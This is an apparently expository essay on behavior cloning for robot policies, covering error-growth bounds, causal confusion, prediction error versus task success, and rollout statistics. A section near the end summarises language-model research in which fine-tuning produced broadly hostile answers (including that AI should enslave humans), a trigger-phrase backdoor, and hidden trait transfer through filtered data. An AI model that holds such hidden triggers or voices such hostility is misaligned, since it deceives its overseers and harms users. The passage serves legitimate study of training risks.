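Both policies have the lowest possible loss on A and would predict a held-out copy of A perfectly. If the bowl slips in 10% of rollouts and Policy 1 recovers from four in five slips, Policy 1 succeeds 98% of the time and Policy 2 succeeds 90% of the time. Whether training produces Policy 1 or Policy 2 depends on the network, its pretraining and the random numbers at the start of training, and A contains no information about these.

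Adding demonstration D, where the operator misses the bowl and tries again, makes Policy 1 more likely but doesn't guarantee it. D's miss happens at the table, before the lift, and the policy may not apply the same correction to a slip halfway to the plate. State inspection can show that the dataset has no mid-air slips, but not how the policy will respond to one.

### Three results on how errors grow

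Theorists have tried to bound how much worse a policy can be than the expert. Depending on their assumptions, the bound ranges from not growing with the length of the task to growing exponentially with it.

The classic bound comes from Ross and Bagnell. Let ε be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If each of the *T* steps costs between 0 and 1, then

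$$\text{extra cost} \le T^2\epsilon$$

If a policy has an error rate of ε per step, the chance of at least one error in *T* steps is at most *T*ε. After an error the policy may do badly for up to *T* steps, so it loses at most *T*²ε steps on average. With ε at 0.01%, this bound is 9 steps for a 300-step task and 36 for a 600-step task. With ε at 1%, the bound for the 300-step task is 900 steps, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the length of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the bound is tight, because some tasks do lose this much.

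They also give a better bound, *uT*ε, when ε measures errors in the states that the policy itself reaches. Here *u*, which Li and Zhang call μ, is the largest loss one error can cause if the expert then takes over. With *u* at 10 and ε at 0.01%, the policy loses at most 0.3 steps on a 300-step task. DAgger aims for this bound by collecting the expert's answers in the states the policy reaches. Nobody can measure this ε from demonstrations alone, because someone has to run the policy to find out which states it reaches.

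Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a much more favorable result for the standard logarithmic loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{reward lost} \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *R* is the highest total reward, *n* is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear. If success earns one point at the end, and training chooses among a million policies using 1,000 demonstrations, the policy's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, with 95% confidence. This holds for 100 steps and for 1,000.

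The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Until they first disagree, the policy and the expert pass through the same states, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever controls the robot, and distribution shift adds nothing to it. The policy then loses at most *R* times this chance. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks didn't widen the gap to the expert, after they adjusted for the larger total reward.

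The result assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly, that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Without shared parameters, the loss can again grow with the length of the task. If the expert's actions in the same state vary, the guarantee improves more slowly, and halving the error may take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

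Human experts also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies how a learner can recover an expert's intended behavior from recordings in which some actions are corrupted. In the worst case, the error of any method that learns only from such recordings grows exponentially with the length of the task. If a share η of the actions is corrupted, the guarantee worsens by a factor of 1/(1−η)^(H+2), where *H* is the number of steps. When η is 5%, the factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 32,000 for 200. An operator's tremor is usually much less harmful, because the resulting actions are close to the correct ones.

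The favorable result has another problem in robotics, where commands are continuous numbers. If the expert moves the gripper 10 millimeters and the policy moves it 10.001, the two actions count as different. Almost every action will differ slightly in this way, so ε in the classic bound is effectively 1. Foster and colleagues' proof also relies on the policy often choosing exactly the expert's action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can predict continuous actions more and more closely as data grows without ever matching one exactly.

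They therefore measure the distance between the two actions, and they construct tasks in which small distances grow quickly. If ε_n is the prediction error that a good learner can reach with *n* demonstrations, the error in a rollout of H steps is at least proportional to 1.05^H ε_n, up to a fixed cap. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This holds even though the expert is smooth and consistent and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away by itself.

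In a much simplified example, the gripper is a distance *x* to one side of its path, and *x* halves at every step without correction. A correction of 0.55*x* in the right direction leaves an offset of 0.05*x*, while the same correction in the wrong direction leaves 1.05*x*. Demonstrations that stay exactly on the path don't show the learner which command moves this robot in which direction. If the learner picks the wrong direction, an offset of 0.1 millimeters grows to 13 millimeters after 100 steps. Making no correction would be safe in this example, but the full construction rules that out because the learner also has to copy corrections that appear in the data.

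| | Ross and Bagnell | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | A different action | Any different action in the whole run | Distance from the expert's action |
| Main assumption | None about the task | A consistent expert that the policy can match exactly | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, a simple policy |
| Effect of the task's length | At most quadratic | None if total reward is fixed, linear if every step earns reward | Exponential in the worst case |

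A "simple" policy in the last column is smooth, uses only the current state, and is equally random in every state. Many modern robot policies lack at least one of these properties. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the difficult task and found that ordinary behavior cloning drifted badly, Diffusion Policy did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time helped further. Zhang and colleagues prove that executing long enough sequences of actions keeps error from growing exponentially in stable systems. They add that a robot is often stable in this sense when a fast low-level controller makes it follow position commands.

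*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyzes another option, which is to round each command to one of a fixed set of values. The policy can then match the expert's choice exactly, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error may itself grow exponentially.

An inspector can measure the number of demonstrations, their length and some of their noise. The recordings don't show whether the network can represent the expert's behavior, and ordinary recordings may show little about how the robot responds to small errors. The same dataset can therefore support a strong guarantee for one robot and policy and none for another.

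### What the expert was responding to

A recording shows what the expert did in each state, but not why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees both the road and the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's actions well, because a driver who is already braking usually continues for a while.

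Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and shows a dashboard light that turns on one frame after the driver starts braking and turns off one frame after the driver stops. The driver brakes ten times, for 20 frames each. A policy that brakes only when the light is on is wrong in the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate. When this policy drives by itself, the light starts off, so the policy never brakes. Nothing is wrong with the demonstrations, and a policy trained on them with the dashboard hidden may drive well.

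*Causal confusion* occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of its cause. de Haan and colleagues deliberately produced it in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the policy could see. The policies predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra information had a lower held-out loss but also a lower score than the policy without it.

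They also cite results from a driving simulator, where researchers trained the same network with and without a history of the car's positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction measure (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

With the history, the network predicted the driver's actions better but drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot, but the network without history did better on all three driving measures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists related failures, including cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the data usually stay stopped, and robots that take shortcuts based on the camera's viewpoint. It also notes that some researchers attribute these failures to distribution shift instead, and that nobody has shown that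 a fix for one transfers to another.

Sometimes the recording omits the cause of the expert's action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light. In robot manipulation, an operator may feel that a bowl is slippery when the recording contains no sign of it.

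In an invented example, a bowl's near rim is greasy half the time, and only the operator can tell. The operator grasps the near rim when it's clean and the far rim otherwise, and always succeeds. The policy can't see the grease, so if it imitates the operator perfectly, it chooses each rim half the time. In a quarter of its rollouts, it grasps the near rim when it's greasy and drops the bowl. Always choosing the far rim would succeed every time, but more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't teach the policy to do that. An inspector might notice that the operator chooses different rims in identical images but couldn't tell whether this was carelessness or skill.

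One way to test a suspected cause is to change it and see what happens. An experimenter could switch on the brake light when the road is clear and ask the driver what to do. If the driver wouldn't brake, the light doesn't cause the braking. A recording can't provide this test, because the light in it comes on only when the driver brakes.

de Haan and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, each subset representing a guess about what the expert responded to. They then test the guesses in one of two ways. They either run the resulting policies and compare their rewards, or ask the expert about states in which the policies disagree. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, so the method estimates how much each input helps instead of trying every combination.

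Running the policies identified the correct causes in the two control tasks within tens of episodes, and in Pong and one other game it restored the score that the policy reached without the misleading input. Querying the expert helped in the control tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger needed, but was ineffective in the Atari games. The researchers suggest that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward. The method also needs each input to describe one aspect of the scene, which camera pixels don't do.

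Another approach is to record more about the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) describes using the expert's gaze during training to guide what the policy attends to. If a driver looks at the traffic light and not at the dashboard, training steers the policy's attention toward the light. Gaze can't show what an operator feels or hears, though.

### Prediction error against task success

Many teams judge a policy by how well it predicts the actions in held-out demonstrations. Running the policy on a robot is much slower, so it would help if prediction error could be used to estimate how often the policy succeeds.

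Cowling (2026, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*) tested this on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained several kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 rollouts. ACT, in the first row, is a policy that predicts long sequences of actions. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success.

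| Policy | Rollouts in which the arm never started | Correlation of error with success | Correlation among policies trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0% | −0.88 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | 0% | −0.55 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | 47% | −0.68 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle starts removed | 9% | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle starts kept | 96% | −0.23 | −0.16 |

The encouraging results in the third column may reflect only the number of demonstrations, since error and success both improve with more of them. That number alone predicted success just as well. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the correlations were close enough to zero to be due to chance.

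Ranking different kinds of policy by their error was misleading. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success rate was +0.90, so policies with lower error tended to succeed less. Diffusion Policy with idle starts had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. The ranking has only five entries, and it partly reflects a difference in scoring, because ACT predicted 100 steps ahead and Diffusion Policy only 24. But SmolVLA and π0.5 both predicted 50 steps ahead and had almost equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73%.

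The main reason was that some policies never moved the arm. A held-out demonstration can't show this failure, because the operator always starts moving eventually. A policy that stays still even scores well on the demonstration's idle opening frames. When Cowling removed these frames from the training data, Diffusion Policy's success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, but the prediction errors did not indicate such an improvement.

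In rollouts where the arm moved, SmolVLA's prediction error was a useful indicator of success, with a correlation of −0.81 between the two. SmolVLA and π0.5 succeeded about equally often in those rollouts, at 71% and 73%.

The training loss can be even more misleading than the error in the final actions. Diffusion Policy learns to remove noise from recorded actions, and its loss averages over all noise levels. During training, this loss on held-out data rose to three to five times its starting value, while the error in the actions the policy produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended training after a tenth of the planned steps.

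Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, address another weakness, which is that most steps hardly matter. Suppose two policies have these median errors on a task where only 20 of 300 steps are decisive:

| | Decisive steps | Other steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Policy Y | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Policy Y looks better over all steps, but Policy X is more accurate while grasping the bowl. Huang and colleagues use a vision-language model to find the decisive parts of each video and count only the errors in those parts. They also allow for small differences in timing and combine overlapping predictions as the robot would.

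Across 27 policies in simulation, the new measure had a correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary error. The policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy, while the policy ranked first by the new measure was the most successful. Among policies that differed only in the amount of training data, higher ordinary error went with higher success (a correlation of +0.90), while the new measure had a correlation of −0.70.

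The measure still depends on who recorded the held-out demonstrations. On two of four real tasks, these came from different operators than the training data, and the correlations were weaker and less consistent. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure can misjudge a policy that solves the task in a valid way that no demonstration shows. Their real-robot comparisons each rank only four policies, so some of the perfect correlations could be due to chance.

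Ordinary prediction error can sometimes be a useful guide to success. *The Great March 100* (2026) reports that, in real-robot tests of three models, lower error clearly tended to go with higher success. Diffusion Policy had larger errors and succeeded less than 25% of the time on most tasks, while π0.5 did best. Prediction error may work well when models differ greatly in how much they have learned, but fail when they differ mainly in something the demonstrations don't contain.

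### Two findings from language models

Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is also a form of behavior cloning. Reviewers can read every example, but two experiments from 2025 show that this may not reveal what the model will learn.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers had selected these eight questions, and the rate was about 6% on a broader set they had fixed in advance.

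A reviewer would have flagged the insecure code but had little reason to expect the fine-tuned model to be hostile on other subjects. The result also depended on more than the code. In a control dataset, the users asked for insecure code for a security class, and fine-tuning on the assistant's answers didn't cause the broad misbehavior. A reviewer who scored only the assistant's code would have missed this difference. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved with the phrase and seemed normal without it, so ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

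Later work found that the effect isn't limited to code and can be reversed. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 40% misaligned answers from models trained on datasets such as bad medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behavior.

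In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which the examples have no visible fault. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. Software removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these answers. When they asked the copy for its favorite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Language models that examined the data couldn't reliably detect the preference.

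The mathematics suggests why filtering by meaning doesn't help. Let Δ be the small difference between the parameters of the teacher (the model that wrote the numbers) and those of the student (the copy), and let **J** describe how the output changes with the parameters. On any prompt, the two outputs differ by about **J**Δ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction **J**ᵀ**J**Δ, and

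$$\Delta^{\top}\mathbf{J}^{\top}\mathbf{J}\Delta = \lVert\mathbf{J}\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's parameters, whatever the prompt is about. This argument applies only when the teacher and student start from the same parameters. In the experiments, the preference usually failed to transfer between models with different starting parameters.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced most of the effect to a small number of words or digits at which teachers with different preferences would have made different choices. Leaving these out of training mostly removed the effect, and rephrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

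None of these experiments involved robots. The closest parallel in robotics is a policy that learns from the successful rollouts of an earlier copy of itself, since the two may share a starting point. A reviewer watching those rollouts would see the robot put a bowl on a plate, but might miss small patterns of behavior that the new policy could learn.

### What a success rate adds

Rollouts measure the policy's success rate, which is what a team wants to know, but usually with few trials. If a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 rollouts, its measured success rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. At a true success rate of 68%, 18 or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and at 99%, 18 or fewer would be similarly rare.

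| Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

Cowling gives the uncertainty for ten rollouts as about ±15 percentage points, but that is roughly one standard error. With five successes in ten, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 81%.

Comparing policies requires even more care. If one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 rollouts and another in 14 of 20, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 24% of the time if the two were equally good. A team would need 299 consecutive rollouts without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a policy fails less than 1% of the time.

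These intervals describe one trained policy, not the dataset it learned from. In Cowling's study, four copies of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of 10 rollouts, respectively. A team that trained only one copy could have concluded that the dataset was nearly useless or that it was adequate, depending on the copy.

The intervals also apply only to the tested conditions. Cowling mostly ran the robot in dimmer light than during recording. With the lights turned up, the same Diffusion Policy checkpoints started moving in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50. A team could not use either rate to predict how often the robot would start moving in another room.

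Tests can also miss a rare event. Suppose the bowl slips in 5% of rollouts. The chance of seeing no slip in 20 rollouts is 36%, and if none occurs, the two policies at the start of this section look identical. A tester could tell them apart by pulling the bowl out of the gripper, but would have to think of that situation first.

### The case for inspecting anyway

Inspection can happen before anyone trains a policy or runs it near people and fragile objects. It can also reveal the cause of a problem, whereas a failed rollout often shows only the result. The arm visibly stands still in the first seconds of Cowling's recordings, and removing those seconds was the most effective repair in the study. But inspection wouldn't have shown which policies needed the repair, and one of them, ACT, always started moving without it.

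Inspecting the data can also show where a policy is likely to be weak. Cowling used the camera images to locate the ball in every demonstration. For policies trained on 12 demonstrations, the two hardest test positions were 38 and 60 millimeters from the nearest training example, while the easiest was 9 millimeters away. This pattern could be partly chance, since there were only ten test positions. It disappeared with 200 demonstrations, when every test position had a training example close by.

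Theory also supports checking coverage. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavior cloning avoids severe error growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough and the expert's corrections keep the system stable. An inspector can estimate the spread from the recordings, but judging stability requires knowledge of the robot.

Inspection is especially useful for known faults that tests would rarely trigger. If wrong labels affect one instruction in 50, a test of 20 randomly chosen instructions has a 67% chance of including none of the affected ones. An audit of the labels can find the faulty recordings directly.

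Cowling recommends using held-out prediction error to decide when to stop training and to catch broken training runs, provided that teams measure the error in the policy's actions and not the loss of a diffusion model. Scoring an ACT checkpoint this way took about three minutes and didn't need a robot.
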